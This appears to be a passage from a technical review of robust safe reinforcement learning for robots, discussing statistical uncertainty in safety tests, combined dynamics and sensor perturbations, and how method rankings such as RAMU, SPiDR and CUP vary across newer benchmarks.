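Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 episodes without a violation, and 299 are needed to show that it is below 1 per cent. Running that many episodes is easy in a simulator but may be impractical on hardware. The hardware results for the Unitree Go1 come from ten trials each, so they are very uncertain.

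Running more episodes with one policy doesn't show how reliable the training method is. If five seeds all produce safe policies, up to 45 per cent of future training runs could produce an unsafe one, by the same calculation with $n=5$. This uncertainty matters to a company that retrains for every new robot, but not to one that will deploy a single tested policy. With five seeds, the measured share of safe policies at any one setting is also always a multiple of 20 per cent.

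Estimates of average cost are uncertain too. Suppose a policy's true average cost is 110, the budget is 100, and the standard deviation across episodes is 60. The average of ten episodes then has a standard error of about 19 and falls below the budget about 30 per cent of the time. If five such policies each run for ten episodes, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will appear to be within budget. A designer who picks the best of several tested policies should therefore test it again on new episodes before relying on its score.

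*RobustRLlib* compares methods on paired episodes, in which every method faces the same random conditions. Pairing removes some of the random variation from the differences between methods, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a single policy's violation rate.

### What the study leaves out

The Suite experiment changes one physical property at a time. Real robots differ from their simulators in several ways at once, and the effects can multiply. A body that is 20 per cent heavier accelerates at 83 per cent of the nominal rate under the same horizontal force, and motors that are 20 per cent weaker reduce the rate to 80 per cent. Together they reduce it to 67 per cent, and a policy that passed both tests separately may fail at that rate.

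*RobustRLlib* tested combined changes in friction, mass, motor strength, pushes and delays on Hopper, using ranges from a real humanoid project. It did the same for a simulated arm that pushes an object. Its strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their nominal score, and the combined changes reduced performance more than any single change did. These methods had no safety constraint, so the result concerns only reward, but a policy that fails at its task under changed dynamics is also unlikely to stay within a cost budget.

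Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since five properties with five values each give 3,125 settings. The designer could instead test the 32 combinations of each property's lowest and highest values, then run several hundred episodes that each draw a random combination from the full ranges. The random episodes estimate the average violation rate over those ranges, while the extreme combinations are more likely to reveal a dangerous setting that doesn't show up in the average.

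The altered simulators in the study also share all their other physics with the training simulator. If that simulator omits tyre forces or motor delays, so do the tests, and a policy can pass at every torso density without being tested against the effect that will make it fail. This was the problem with the race car, whose failures As and colleagues exposed only by testing in a simulator with extra physics. A second simulator from a different developer would be a reasonable check, because it probably makes different mistakes.

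A policy that is robust to changed dynamics may not be robust to sensor errors. *Fuz-RL* tested RAMU with noisy observations on four tasks that Queeney and Benosman had not used. On three of them, RAMU had a lower share of violations than PPO-Lagrangian, an ordinary safe method with a Lagrange multiplier. On the fourth, balancing a pole, RAMU's share was 49 per cent and PPO-Lagrangian's was 40 per cent. When a disturbance altered the robot's actions, RAMU did better than PPO-Lagrangian on one task, the same on one and worse on two. For a camera-guided two-armed robot in *RobustRLlib*, sensor errors reduced performance far more than changes in physics did. The policy kept 95 per cent of its nominal performance at the largest change in gravity but only 33 per cent at the strongest image blur.

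Ten episodes will also usually miss rare, severe events. Suppose a policy costs 95 in 99 episodes out of 100 and 1,000 in the other one, because the robot falls at the start and never gets up. Its true average is 104, which is over budget, but there is a 90 per cent chance that ten episodes contain no fall and the measured average is 95. Running more episodes helps. Starting some of them with the robot in a precarious state, such as already tilted, also helps, but the designer then has to estimate separately how often such states occur.

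### Do the rankings hold up?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test the same methods, or closely related ones, on other tasks. Robust training mostly keeps its overall advantage, but the ranking of the robust methods doesn't seem to be stable.

The most detailed rerun of RAMU is in *Fuz-RL*, with ten seeds and ten episodes per test. Under changed dynamics, the results for RAMU and two ordinary safe methods were:

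| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: violations, return | CUP: violations, return | RAMU: violations, return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 27%, 87 | 30%, 50 | 20%, 86 |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 21%, 91 | 18%, 77 | 14%, 79 |
| Quadrotor, stabilising | 28%, 142 | 14%, 117 | 17%, 120 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 58%, 203 | 12%, 152 | 31%, 123 |

RAMU had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on all four tasks, which agrees with the original study. But its return was lower on all four, whereas in the Suite it was 8 per cent higher than that of ordinary safe learning. CUP (Conservative Update Policy), which has no protection against changed dynamics, had fewer violations than RAMU on both quadrotor tasks. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, a designer might gain as much from trying a second ordinary algorithm as from adding robustness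 to the first.

*RobustRLlib*, published in October 2026, is the broadest of the newer benchmarks. On its standard tasks, which measure only reward, robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones under the mildest changes but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe. *RobustRLlib* also tests RAMU and SPiDR on two further tasks, the drawer and walking with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, and concludes that only these robust safe methods, SPiDR in particular, combined good performance with safety on both. On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest reward stayed upright in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived late.

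SPiDR's lead over RAMU is consistent with the earlier hardware tests, but the comparison is uneven. RAMU trained in the nominal simulator, as its designers intended, while SPiDR trained across simulators with varied physics. The benchmark also had to adapt RAMU to PPO, which is not its original learning algorithm. The result gives a designer with an adjustable simulator a reason to prefer SPiDR. It is weaker evidence about the setting RAMU was made for, where no such simulator exists. Neither *RobustRLlib* nor *Fuz-RL* includes OTP, so they can't confirm its lead over RAMU.

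Results for the policy updates are even less stable. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares a new method, RCVI, with robust CRPO, RRPO, the epigraph method and the robust policy gradient of Ganguly and colleagues. In two small altered environments, only RCVI met the constraint in both. Ganguly and colleagues had earlier found that their own method outperformed the epigraph method and robust CRPO. Each new method came first in its own paper, and differences in tuning and choice of tasks probably explain part of this.

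The size of the change in the test also matters. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trained a simulated two-legged runner with a perturbation level of 2.0 and tested it at 1.5. The policy stayed under its limit and earned the highest reward of the methods compared. But if a larger number means a stronger perturbation, the test was milder than the training and didn't measure how the policy handles changes beyond the training range.

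The rankings could also depend on how cost is defined, since the Suite experiment covers only cart position, joint speed and joint angle. *CRAX* (2026), a newer safe reinforcement learning benchmark, has an adjustable budget and includes costs for collisions, speed, height, forbidden contacts and leaving a permitted area. Rerunning RAMU and OTP on such tasks with altered physics, at both a loose and a tight budget, would test whether their gains depend on the type of safety constraint.
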